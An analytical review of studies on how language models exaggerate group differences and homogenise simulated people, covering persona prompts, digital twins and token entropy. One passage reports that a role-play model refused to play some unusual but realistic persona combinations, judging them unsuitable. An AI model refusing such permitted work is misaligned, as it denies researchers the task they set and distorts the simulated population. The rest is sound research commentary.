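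The large falls may come from the way κ is calculated. To avoid dividing by zero, Jeoung and colleagues add 1 to the count of every possible answer. If a model always gives a certain answer for Republicans and never for Democrats, the ratio in the square brackets is 21 after 20 repetitions but only 6 after five. On four of the ten questions, GPT-4's κ with the explanation is exactly 6/21 of its original value. On legal rights, for example, it fell from 111.65 to 31.9. Asking each question five times instead of 20 would produce this fall even if the model's answers stayed the same.

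κ also ignores distance. A model that always answers 5 for Republicans and 4 for Democrats gets the same ratio as one that always answers 7 and 1. So the falls in κ are poor evidence that the prompts reduce exaggeration. Comparing the average placements before and after each prompt would be a better test.

### Inkblots and abstract art

Politics is a poor subject for detecting invented differences because the parties really disagree. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg) uses four Rorschach inkblots and eight abstract artworks, which groups have little reason to see differently. A first-order response is what a person sees in an image, given as three objects, three concepts and a feeling. A second-order response is what someone predicts members of a group will see.

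They recruited 300 people to give first-order responses to four images each. For each of five pairs of groups, such as men and women, another 300 people predicted both groups' responses to two images. GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision gave first-order responses under prompts such as "You are a Republican" and made predictions using the same instructions people received. Each model answered each prompt 80 times, 20 at each of four temperatures.

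Both models' responses had lower entropy than people's for every pair of groups, in both tasks and at every temperature. To measure the differences between groups, Zhao and colleagues gave each list of seven words to the same two models and asked which group it more likely came from. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with GPT-4o mini as the classifier and then with Llama. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

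| Groups | People, first-order | People, second-order | GPT-4o mini, first-order | GPT-4o mini, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 49.3 / 46.0 | 65.0 / 57.4 | 50.5 / 54.0 | 90.4 / 83.8 |
| Men and women | 53.8 / 48.9 | 74.8 / 63.8 | 50.9 / 50.7 | 84.9 / 71.0 |
| Extroverts and introverts | 60.0 / 54.9 | 77.1 / 79.0 | 77.3 / 82.8 | 99.9 / 99.6 |
| City and country people | 50.8 / 49.0 | 74.9 / 67.0 | 55.6 / 52.7 | 95.4 / 94.4 |
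| Morning and night people | 51.9 / 50.8 | 78.2 / 71.8 | 64.7 / 59.1 | 97.0 / 79.9 |

Accuracy was 46–60% for people's own responses, 57–79% for their predictions, 72–97% for Llama's predictions, and up to 99.9% for GPT-4o mini's. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people moderately exaggerate faint tendencies, whereas the models "hallucinate" stereotypes unrelated to what people see.

### Did the models invent the differences?

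Using the models under study as classifiers could inflate the results if each model recognises its own clichés. This is probably not the main problem, because Llama classified GPT-4o mini's predictions correctly slightly more often (86% on average) than its own (84%). It classified people's predictions correctly 68% of the time. But the choice of classifier affects the size of the result. For men and women, Llama's accuracy was only 7 points higher on GPT-4o mini's predictions than on people's.

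A more serious problem is that the classifiers can detect only differences that match a model's associations with each group. If men and women saw different things in an inkblot, but not the things a model associates with men and women, accuracy would still be near 50%. A separate comparison of word lists, which used no classifier, also found little difference between groups in people's own responses. But only about 100 people saw each image, so that comparison could easily miss a small difference.

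High accuracy doesn't require a large difference between group averages either, if answers within each group vary little. If two groups average 2.8 and 3.2 on some scale with a standard deviation of 1.0, the best possible guess about which group an answer came from is right 58% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is right 98% of the time. Some of the 99.9% accuracy may therefore reflect how little the model's predictions vary. Low variation can't explain the whole result, because GPT-4o mini's first-order responses were also repetitive, but the classifiers could barely tell its Republicans from its Democrats.

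The second-order instructions, unlike the first-order prompts, also falsely stated that research had found significant differences between the groups. GPT-4o mini's political responses went from 50.5% to 90.4% when the model was asked to predict both groups' answers and told that the groups differ. Giving two different lists is the obvious response to such instructions. People who read the same statement separated the groups less than the models did, so the models do differ from people. But the experiment can't show how far apart the models would have placed the groups without that statement.

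By the same figures, people invent differences too. The classifiers couldn't tell real Republicans' responses from Democrats', but they did better than chance on people's predictions of those responses. Representativeness can't explain this unless there are real differences too small for the study to detect. The evidence that people exaggerate while models invent comes mainly from a two-dimensional map of the responses' embeddings, where people's predictions lie near their own responses and models' predictions lie further from theirs. The map shows how much the words changed, but not whether the predicted difference between two groups is in the same direction as any real one.

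The paper's abstract reports that the stereotypes persisted after fine-tuning on participants' data, but the experiment it describes put the data in the prompt and did not change the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini one participant's responses to three images and had it predict that person's response to a fourth. Entropy was higher than with the "You are a Republican" prompts, but still lower than in people's responses. Like people's responses, the model's were nearly as similar between groups as within them. So on this task the model was still too uniform, but it did not invent group differences. The researchers did not repeat the second-order task with participants' data.

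### Large gaps, small gaps and no gap

Both models in the inkblot study were small, older models. Chen and colleagues tested newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on real survey questions and needed no classifier. One question asked whether the government or people themselves should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. The share of real people who answered on the self-reliant side of the scale differed by less than 5 percentage points between education levels, but in the model's answers that share differed by 74 points.

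Sonnet also got the most extreme group wrong in 50% of comparisons on the American survey and 72% on the World Values Survey. A model that only enlarged real gaps would keep the groups in order. However, the human figures come from the full surveys and the model's from about 100 simulated people per question, so chance could also put the wrong group at the top. If 100 people were spread evenly over seven political categories and each had a 20% chance of giving a certain answer, the highest and lowest categories would typically differ by nearly 30 points through chance alone. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 74-point gap, which has a 95% interval of 60 to 86.

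Exaggeration and invention predict different patterns over many questions. According to the formula, a model's gap is a multiple of the real one, so it should be zero where the groups agree. If a model instead treats the groups as different whatever the question, it will produce a gap even there. Jeoung and colleagues' ten political questions allow a rough check. The lines that best fit their reported averages are

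GPT-3.5's gap = 1.40 + 1.89 × real gap

people's gap = 0.54 + 0.91 × real gap

GPT-3.5's gaps correlate with the real ones at 0.78, so they are not arbitrary, but for Llama 2 the correlation is just 0.38. The line fitted to GPT-3.5's gaps also predicts a gap of 1.4 points on a question where the parties' supporters agree completely, which the formula can't explain. People also seem to add about half a point to every gap rather than multiply it. Ten questions are too few to be confident of this pattern, and GPT-3.5's 1.4 points are only borderline statistically significant.

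Exaggeration is more likely than invention where groups really differ and people often write about the difference, since the corpus would then link each group with its typical views. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a preregistered test on everyday matters such as how often people walk. For three of the four kinds of group tested, the simulated responses correctly predicted which questions would show a difference between groups, and in which direction. But models can also underestimate real differences, as recent ones did when Eriksson and colleagues asked them about norms in 90 societies. If a model halved the real gap between two groups, γ would be −0.25.

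A model is more likely to invent a difference when its training data contains a lot about the group but little about the question being asked. For example, the data probably contains a lot about extroverts at parties but little about what they see in inkblots. A model that predicts extroverts will see a "crowd" or "celebration" in an inkblot would be extending an association from parties to a subject where it may not hold. Someone studying inkblots would see this as an invented difference, even if the original association is partly true.

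Models can also form stereotypes about groups that have no associations. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) explains how people can come to see differences between identical groups. Suppose members of two groups each succeed at a job 60% of the time, and an employer tries one person from each. There is a 24% chance that the first fails and the second succeeds. An employer who then always hires from the group with the better record will never hire from the first group again, so its record will stay at zero.

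*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models do something similar when they assign tasks to members of artificial groups that don't differ. The models divided the work less fairly than people did, and newer and larger models were worse. In *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025), AI agents identified only by number also developed stereotypes about one another within single runs, but there was no consistent bias across many runs. This process needs repeated decisions with feedback, so it can't affect a single story or survey answer. Because its results vary from run to run, it also can't explain why so many models have the same stereotypes about the same real groups.

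## Detailed profiles and the pull toward the group average

A model given only someone's age, party or nationality has little to base its answers on except what it has learned about the group. Adding details such as the person's job, income, health, hobbies and values restores surprisingly little individuality, and part of the reason is unrelated to stereotypes. This matters for the "digital twins" that companies already sell, which are models that answer as a specific person based on a long profile.

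### The best guess and the plausible person

In the earlier worked example, two groups of people averaged 2.8 and 3.2 on a five-point scale. A model that must predict people's answers from their group alone minimizes its average squared error by answering 2.8 for everyone in one group and 3.2 for everyone in the other. These predictions involve no prejudice and match the gap between the groups exactly, but they don't vary within either group.

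A longer profile helps only as far as it predicts the answer. If it explains a share R² of the variance in people's answers, then

standard deviation of the best guesses = √R² × standard deviation of people's answers

If a profile explains 20% of the variance, which is good for a social survey, the best guesses based on it have only 45% of the human spread. For the same reason, a perfect predictor in Ziaei's study would have had a ratio of about 0.31.

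Best guesses can also exaggerate differences between groups when the model has to choose one option. If 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy, the model matches the most people by answering "support" for everyone in the first group and "oppose" for everyone in the second. The gap between the groups is then 100 percentage points in the model's answers, when the real gap is 10.

In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) gave models profiles of real Turkish survey respondents, which included their values but not their party preference, and had the models predict how each person had voted in a past election. The largest party won 42.6% of the actual vote but 88.0% of the simulated vote. Özkan points out that the survey left out much of what decides a vote, such as identity and opinions of the candidates, so supporters of very different parties had similar profiles.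 When profiles hardly distinguish the parties' supporters, the largest party is the best guess for nearly everyone.

A model could instead simulate a plausible individual by choosing each answer as often as people with that profile give it. This would reproduce the variety within the group but double the average squared error for individuals, because the model's answer and the person's answer would vary independently around the same average. A prompt that asks what a certain person would say doesn't specify whether the user wants the most accurate guess or a realistic population.

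### What two models did with 31 attributes

To find out which of these models do, Suchecki and Florès (*Answering the persona, not the person*, 2026) built 14,000 profiles from real respondents to the European Social Survey in 28 countries. Each profile gave the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and their ratings of 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered fifteen attitude questions as each person. The table shows how much of the variance in the answers a regression on the profile could explain, with the variance of people's answers set to 1. The row for a perfect best guess is derived from the row for people.

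| | Explained by the profile | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Perfect best guess | 0.192 | 0 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Plausible draws would match the row for people. The models' answers match neither that pattern nor the one for best guesses. As with best guesses, they varied too little among people with similar profiles. But they also varied two to three times too much *between* profiles, which would not happen if a model gave the average answer for each profile. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question repeatedly did not make up for the missing variation among similar people, because the variance across its repeated answers was only 12% of the variance that the profile leaves unexplained in people.

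Choosing the most common answer could explain some of the excess, as in the 55% and 45% example. But if the models were making good guesses, their answers should also be accurate. A regression trained on people's answers to the same questions made predictions that correlated with individuals' answers at 0.44, while plausible draws would correlate at about 0.19. The models were in between, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

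The models seem to have given too much weight to whichever value sounded most like the question. On whether the government should reduce income differences, the person's rating of equal treatment accounted for 67% of the explained variance in GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 14% in people's. Among people, country was the best predictor. On whether children should learn obedience, GPT-5-mini's answers depended so heavily on the profile, especially the rating for following rules, that the variance explained by the profile exceeded the total variance in people's answers.

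This is exaggeration, but mostly not of demographic stereotypes. The models acted as if anyone who values equal treatment must want redistribution, when many such people don't. They also used the equivalent of seven or eight equally important attributes, compared with six for people. Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimated one or two in their tests with short profiles. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential attributes for each question, about half of the explained variance disappeared, and GPT-5-mini relied more heavily on the remaining attributes. The values always came last in the profile, immediately before the question, which may have increased their influence.

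### What a longer profile leaves out

Profiles may leave out much of what makes people individual. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, studied this with data from about 2,000 Americans who had answered some of the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. The researchers subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer to get that person's deviation from the average. About 61% of the variance in these deviations was stable over time, so most of it wasn't noise.

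Nearly all of the stable part was specific to particular questions. General tendencies, such as giving higher answers than other people to most questions, accounted for 6.4 of the 61 percentage points, and question-specific deviations accounted for 54.8. In the researchers' example, one person likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. Knowing this person's age, job and personality would help little in predicting either preference. A person's own earlier answer to a question recovered 58% of the stable question-specific part, whereas GPT-4.1-mini recovered about 10% from a profile that didn't include that answer.

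Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used longer profiles than Suchecki and Florès did. They gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters in all, and had it predict the same person's answers in 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model's accuracy was 0.748 with the full profile, 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts, and 0.734 with no profile.

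This measure understates the value of the extra detail, because most of the accuracy comes from knowing how people in general answer. Ahn and colleagues reanalysed the same predictions and found that giving every participant the average answer of the others was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1 with full profiles. They then measured how much of the variance in people's deviations from the average the model could explain. It explained 0.1% with no profile, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full profile, so the full profile doubled the share explained by demographics, but that share was still very small. A regression that used the same records and also learned from other participants' answers explained 9.0%, which suggests that the model missed some useful information in the records, but that they did not contain much.

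The content of the details matters more than their number. On ten questions about support for policies, the model's predictions captured question-specific deviations accounting for 13.4% of the variance, compared with 0.4% on 29 other questions. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* reports a related pattern. With personas, models predicted answers better on divisive questions than on questions where most people agree, and without personas the reverse was true.

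Adding some kinds of detail to a persona can narrow the spread of answers further. In Özkan's study, simulated Turks had about half the human spread on survey questions, and adding a backstory reduced it to between 0.20 and 0.37 of the human spread. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, measured the distances between a model's internal activations for different personas. In Qwen-72B, the average distance fell by about 60% as the personas grew from just an age and a gender to the most detailed descriptions, though closer activations don't necessarily mean more similar answers. In a marketing test, personas with only an age and a gender predicted people's behaviour with 61.8% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for customer profiles written by experts. Those profiles differed in content as well as length, so the test doesn't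 show that the added detail itself lowered accuracy.

Training can make simulated people vary more without making them match the individuals they represent. After fine-tuning on participants' earlier answers, GPT-4.1's spread on the new studies rose from 63% to 93% of the human level. But its predictions of question-specific deviations got worse, accounting for 1.7% of the variance, down from 4.3%. The simulated people now differed from each other about as much as real people do, but these differences mostly didn't match those between the real participants.

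### Closer to the group's centre than the person is

Zhong and colleagues tested directly whether profiles pull a model's answers towards the group centroid. They took 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and gave seven models each person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. The models answered 55 questions about values as that person. Let M be the model's list of answers, H the person's own list, and C the centroid of a group the person belongs to, made up of the group's median answer to each question. The model has homogenised this person if

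‖M − C‖ < ‖H − C‖

which means that its answers are closer to the group's centre than the person's own answers are. The homogenization rate is the share of people for whom this is true, averaged over the six attributes that define the groups. If the researchers replaced the model's answers with those of another random member of the group, that member would be closer to the centre about half the time, so the human baseline is 50%.

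The table shows the rates with a profile and with a conversation instead. It also shows the spread within groups as a multiple of the human spread.

| Model | Rate, profile | Rate, conversation | Spread, profile | Spread, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.2% | 71.7% | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.1 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4% | 46.7% | 0.49 | 0.44 |
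| QwQ-32B | 66.9% | 52.4% | 1.04 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.3% | 43.8% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0% | 19.5% | 0.58 | 0.57 |

A high rate alone is not evidence of stereotyping. A model that always made the best possible guess would score close to 100%, because the best guess about someone we know little about is near the centre of their group. A model could also score well above 50% without using group membership, if it gave everyone moderate answers that happened to be near the centre of every group.

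Zhong and colleagues used a permutation test to check for this. They shuffled people's group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. If the model's answers were close to the middle of the whole population but no closer to the person's own group, shuffling would make little difference. For five of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, the real rate was higher than at least 95% of the shuffled rates for all six attributes.

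So the pull towards the person's own group is real in these models, but it may be small. GPT-5.1's rate averaged 5.4 standard deviations above the shuffled rates. With 1,000 people, rates of this size should vary by only about 1.4 percentage points between shuffles, so the excess is roughly seven points. By this rough calculation, GPT-5.1 would still have scored above 70% with random groups, and most of its homogenization would be a pull towards people in general.

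### A profile that made a model less accurate

Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between a person's 55 answers and the model's. Profiles raised it by 0.03 to 0.27 in five of the seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.599 to 0.550, yet the model homogenized 69.4% of the people. The researchers conclude that a drive for accuracy can't be the cause of the homogenization.

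This is a good argument against the strictest form of the purely statistical explanation. Extra information can't make an ideal predictor worse on average, because the predictor could always ignore it. So Qwen2.5-7B was not making the best possible guesses from the profiles.

But the model may have been making bad predictions. If a model wrongly associates a lack of schooling with strict views on every moral question, it will give many people with little schooling the same wrong answers, which reduces both its accuracy and the variety within the group. The result therefore rules out ideal prediction in this model, but not the more general idea that models give one typical answer per profile. The 69.4% rate is also weaker evidence about groups than it looks, because it was significantly above the shuffled rates for only three of the six attributes. The profile does seem to have pulled answers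 towards some centre, since the researchers put the rate without a profile at about 50%, but that centre may not have been the one for the person's own group.

The distances between groups are better evidence that shrinkage isn't the only effect. A model that gave each person their group's average answer would leave the groups as far apart as they really are. When Qwen2.5-7B was given profiles, the groups in its answers were 1.40 times as far apart as the real ones, and five of the seven models exaggerated the distance. Having to choose one option per question could explain part of this, but the models also made wrong inferences from the profiles, as the two in Suchecki and Florès's study did.

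### Conversations in place of profiles

The rate fell in all seven models when a conversation replaced the profile, and GPT-5.1's fell from 80.8% to 32.4%. In each conversation, a user mentions the same facts as the profile while asking a chatbot for career or investment advice. A 57-year-old clerk in Serbia, for example, asks which short course would raise his pay fastest. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a compact list of labels calls up a group prototype, while a conversation supplies evidence about the individual that overrides it.

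The conversations could hardly have contained such evidence, though, because GPT-5 wrote the user's side from the demographic profile. GPT-5 made up anything else the clerk reveals about himself, so those details give the model no information about how the real Serbian respondent answered the survey.

A model that gave everyone the same eccentric answers would have a homogenization rate close to zero, so a rate below 50% doesn't show individuality either. In six of the seven models, answers within groups became more alike with conversations, even though the homogenization rate fell. The exception was GPT-5.1, whose spread rose from 0.55 to 0.69 of the human level. Its answers moved away from the centre of the group without moving closer to the person, and its accuracy fell from 0.613 to 0.539 after conversations about careers and to 0.574 after conversations about investments.

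The researchers also used 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. In three of the four models tested, answers were significantly further from the group's centre with these conversations than with profiles. The conversations contain real information about their users, but the test measured only distance from the centre, so it has the same weakness.

The rate fell as conversations got longer, but the pattern differed by model. In a test on 200 people, GPT-5.1's rate was 85.1% after one exchange about careers, 80.5% after three and 23.6% after the full five. The users had mentioned most of their demographic facts in their first message, so the later drop must come from something else in the conversation. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell more gradually, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell only from 77.3% to 72.9%. An explanation based on how compactly the prompt presents a person's demographics doesn't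 predict such different patterns.

### Personas with 26 attributes

The studies described so far compared simulated people with real individuals or groups. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a whole simulated population is as varied as a real one. They created 1,144 fictional personas with 26 attributes each, including religion, occupation, hobbies, medical history, criminal record and levels of five personality traits. Eight post-trained models took on these personas to complete a 44-statement personality questionnaire, judge 131 moral dilemmas and introduce themselves.

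Each completed questionnaire is a point in a space with 44 dimensions. The researchers compared these points with the answers of 2,058 Americans in three ways:

- Coverage measures how much of the human range the personas reach. The researchers drew a sphere around each real person, just large enough to include a fixed number of that person's nearest neighbours, and counted the spheres that contained at least one persona.
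- Uniformity measures whether the personas are spread out or clumped together. A value of 0.5 indicates a random scatter, and values closer to 1 indicate tight clusters.
- Complexity measures in how many independent ways neighbouring personas differ. Beads on a long, winding string could pass close to everyone in a room, but neighbouring beads would differ only in how far along the string they are.

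| | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model came close to people on all three measures. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model made for role-play, gave the most complex answers, but almost none of them resembled a real person's. Qwen3-4B's answers covered most of the human range but were only half as complex as people's. Suchecki and Florès found a similar loss with a different measure. People's answers to their fifteen questions varied in nearly ten independent ways, while both models' answers varied in only about five. Coverage grew only slowly when Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100.

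The models that followed their personas most faithfully also produced the largest differences between them. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait. In every model whose questionnaire scores closely tracked these levels, personas with high and low levels differed by more than six standard deviations on average, and in Qwen3-32B they differed by 13.7. Xiao and colleagues note that human groups usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations.

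That contrast overstates the difference, because the human groups weren't selected for the trait. If a trait follows a bell curve and researchers sort real people into thirds by their own scores, the means of the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4.1 within-group standard deviations. The models still exceed this, but not by a factor of 20 or more. Much of the excess must come from too little variety within each level. Scores on a five-point scale can't differ by more than 4 points, so a gap of 13.7 standard deviations is possible only if the standard deviation is below 0.3. Personas with the same assigned level got almost the same score, whatever their other 25 attributes were.

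Another role-play model, HER-32B, refused to play some unusual combinations of traits, such as an accountant who was neurotic, disagreeable and had no education. One reason it gave was that this temperament might not suit a stable accounting career. The researchers had kept such personas on purpose, because people like this exist. Leaving them out makes the simulated group less varied even before the questions begin.

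### Training models to play characters

Xiao and colleagues found lower coverage on the personality questionnaire in three models trained for role-play than in the models they were built from. Coverage was 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B but 0.16 for CoSER-Llama-8B, a version that other developers had fine-tuned on characters from literature, and 83.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers were a neutral 3. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B for role-play themselves, its coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56. Coverage was 0.38 for HER-32B, which comes from the same original model and also went through reinforcement learning.

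Role-play training did not solve the problem, but it did not narrow all of the answers either. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of answers that Llama used on the five-point scale rose from 2.99 to 4.27 after fine-tuning. A model that answers 3 to most statements about personality may have become worse at filling in questionnaires, rather than coming to treat people as more alike. The wider range on the dilemmas could also be noise, since the experiment does not show that the answers suited the personas better.

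### Sameness without political camps

The moral dilemmas also produced sameness that group stereotypes can't explain. Qwen3-4B gave nearly all personas the same judgements, with an effective number of 1.20 answers per dilemma, and on 17 of the 131 dilemmas all 1,144 personas agreed. If the model had been sorting personas into political camps, political identity would have explained a good part of the remaining variation. It explained 0.5%, and no more than that in any other model.

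The prompt's instruction to judge each dilemma as an impartial observer probably contributed to this, because it encourages the same answer from everybody. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to compare, so political identity may explain just as little among real people, particularly if the dilemmas concern private quarrels rather than public policy. But even if 0.5% is the right figure for politics, 1,144 people with different ages, religions and personalities would be unlikely to agree unanimously on 17 dilemmas.

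## Token probabilities and temperature

Qwen3-4B gave 1,144 personas the same judgement. Either the model must have given that judgement a probability close to 1, or the sampler must have picked the most likely judgement every time. Homogeneity bias could arise in the same two ways. A model may concentrate its probability on fewer next words when it writes about some groups than about others, which makes stories about those groups more alike. Alternatively, the probabilities may differ only slightly between groups, and the sampler may enlarge the difference.

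### What the sampler can add

Suppose a model is choosing an occupation for a character. For one group, it gives one occupation a probability of 0.4 and six others 0.1 each. For another group, it gives all seven the same probability. At a temperature of 1, two characters from the first group have different occupations 78% of the time, compared with 86% for two characters from the second.

At a temperature of 0.5, the first group's main occupation rises from 40% to 73% of characters, and two members have different occupations only 46% of the time. For the second group that figure stays at 86%, because equal probabilities remain equal at any temperature. At a temperature of 2, the first group's main occupation falls to 25%, and two members have different occupations 84% of the time, almost as often as in the second group. So applying the same temperature to both groups can turn a small difference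 in variety into a large one or nearly remove it.

Another common setting, top-p, has a similar effect. Nucleus sampling discards the least likely tokens, and top-p sets how much of the total probability it keeps. With top-p at 0.4, the first group would have one possible occupation and the second would have three.

Neither setting can create a gap between two groups if the model's probabilities are the same for both, although *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) notes that samplers for diffusion language models can depart from those probabilities in other ways. If this account of homogeneity bias is right, the probabilities should be more concentrated for the groups the model portrays as uniform, and raising the temperature should shrink the gap.

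### A paper that reversed its conclusion

Lee and Jeon tested whether token probabilities are more concentrated, and the two versions of their paper reach different conclusions. In the first version, from January 2025, models wrote about images of faces. GPT-4 Turbo's next-token probabilities were more concentrated when it wrote about Black people and women, but only some of the other models showed the same pattern.

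For the revised version, from May 2025, they replaced the faces with written labels. They wrote 200 prompts such as "Write a 30-word story about a Black man facing a moral dilemma" and gave each one to six models in four versions, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. At every token, they recorded the probabilities of the 20 likeliest candidates, the most that OpenAI's interface provides, and calculated the entropy. They then fitted a regression:

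entropy = baseline + race + gender + (race × gender) + token position + error

They also measured how similar the stories were, using the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 and a regression with the same race and gender terms. The table shows how stories about Black men and White women differed from stories about White men. Under the hypothesis, entropy should be lower when similarity is higher.

| Model | Similarity, Black men | Similarity, White women | Entropy, Black men | Entropy, White women |
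|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.040 | +0.058 | +0.005 | +0.006 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +0.019 | +0.035 | +0.015 | +0.013 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.039 | +0.051 | −0.019 | +0.005 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.053 | +0.036 | −0.010 | +0.002 |
| Chocolatine-14B | −0.014 | +0.040 | +0.045 | +0.018 |
| Phi-4 | +0.052 | +0.016 | 0.000 | +0.001 |

With men and women combined, stories about Black people were more alike than stories about White people in every model except Chocolatine, a small open model. Stories about women were more alike than stories about men in every model except Phi-4, whose stories about Black women were less alike than those about Black men.

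The entropy differences are much less consistent. None of the gender differences is statistically significant, and all six are slightly above zero, the opposite direction from the hypothesis. In the published table, only two of the racial differences are significant, those for DeepSeek and Chocolatine. In the text, Lee and Jeon also report significantly lower entropy when GPT-4.1 writes about Black people, but the table gives a coefficient of −0.019 with a standard error of 0.011, which is not significant. The text also gives Chocolatine's coefficient as 0.074, while the table has 0.045.

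The title of Lee and Jeon's revised paper states that token sampling uncertainty does not explain homogeneity bias. They recommend looking for the cause in the training data and in how models represent groups internally.

The gender results support them. The race results are less clear, because both significant differences are in the direction the hypothesis predicts. DeepSeek's stories about Black men were more alike and its entropy was lower, whereas Chocolatine's stories were less alike and its entropy was higher. Over all six models, the racial gaps in similarity and entropy correlate at −0.89. Without Chocolatine, the correlation is only −0.57, which could easily be chance with five models. DeepSeek's entropy difference could also be chance, since it is barely significant and the regressions tested 18 race and gender effects.

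### Two bits of wording and two bits of plot

The model's probabilities can have equal entropy for two groups and still be more varied for one group in other respects. If the sampler follows those probabilities, each story is a random draw from the model's distribution over whole stories about that group, so any lasting difference in how alike the two groups' stories are must be a difference between their distributions. The revised results show only that this difference mostly doesn't appear in the average entropy per token.

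One reason is that entropy does not depend on what the words mean. Suppose that in stories about White men, a model gives equal probability to four professions (carpenter, judge, nurse and pilot) and then always writes "said" when the character speaks. In stories about Black men, it always writes "carpenter" and then gives equal probability to "said", "replied", "answered" and "remarked". For each group, one choice has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits and the other has an entropy of zero. The average entropy is therefore the same, even though the Black men are all carpenters and their stories vary only in the verb used for speech.

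Most of the entropy in these stories probably comes from wording. On average over many texts, the entropies of successive tokens add up to the entropy of the whole text. GPT-4.1's stories had about 41 tokens each, with an average entropy of about 0.9 bits per token, for a total of about 38 bits. This is equivalent to choosing with equal probability among about 270 billion stories. There can't be anywhere near that many distinct plots for a 30-word story about a power outage, so most of these stories must differ only in wording.

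Averaging over tokens can also hide a difference at the few words that matter. Suppose a model chooses between two professions, evenly for White men but 90:10 for Black men. Two White men would have the same profession 50% of the time, and two Black men 82% of the time. The entropy at that word would be 1 bit for White men and 0.47 bits for Black men. Averaged over a story of 41 tokens, the difference is only 0.013 bits per token. The standard error for race in most of Lee and Jeon's models was about 0.011, so they would probably have missed a difference this small.

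In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for forking tokens, single tokens that change how the rest of a text turns out. For example, if a story begins with Billy waking up in a hotel or in a spaceship, that one word decides what kind of story follows, while most other words could change without affecting the plot. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer questions from seven collections. They then went back to each token in an answer, substituted other likely tokens, and had the model finish the answer many times from there. In one case, the model's most likely answer switched abruptly at the 34th token from the actress Robin Tunney, which was correct, to Mia Sara. Some forking tokens were as minor as punctuation marks.

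High entropy alone does not identify the decisive words. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that when language models reasoned, only a fifth of tokens had an entropy above 0.672, and about half were below 0.01. But *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were involved in planning, and most only varied the phrasing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a high-entropy choice between "company" and "company's". Stories may differ from reasoning, but the profession example requires only one decisive word among many unimportant ones.

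### The twenty likeliest tokens

Recording only 20 candidates causes a different problem, which is worst when the model has many options. Suppose a model chooses evenly among 100 first names for one group and among 20 for another. The true entropies are 6.64 and 4.32 bits. But the 20 names recorded for the first group account for only a fifth of the probability, so Lee and Jeon's formula gives 0.2 × 6.64 = 1.33 bits, and the group with five times as many names appears to have less variety. Rescaling the recorded probabilities to add up to 1 would hide the difference by giving both groups 4.32 bits.

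In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) calculated entropy from only the 100 most likely tokens. This probably had little effect on the averages, because most tokens have only a few plausible candidates, and their main findings about entropy held when they repeated the analysis with 5,000. But names and occupations, which are among the words that matter most for how varied a group looks, are also among those with the most candidates.

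Cheng and colleagues also tested whether average entropy predicts how much answers vary in meaning. They had base and fine-tuned versions of three models answer 100 prompts for each of four tasks, including story writing, and repeated each prompt 100 times. They measured the average cosine distance, D, between answers to the same prompt. After controlling for length, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in entropy multiplied D / (1 − D) by 2.0 in the base models and by 7.5 in the fine-tuned ones.

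They conclude that fine-tuned models convert uncertainty into variety of meaning more efficiently. The steeper slope could also arise because fine-tuned models have much lower entropy. If extra entropy adds more variety when entropy is low, these models would have a steeper slope even if fine-tuning had changed nothing else.

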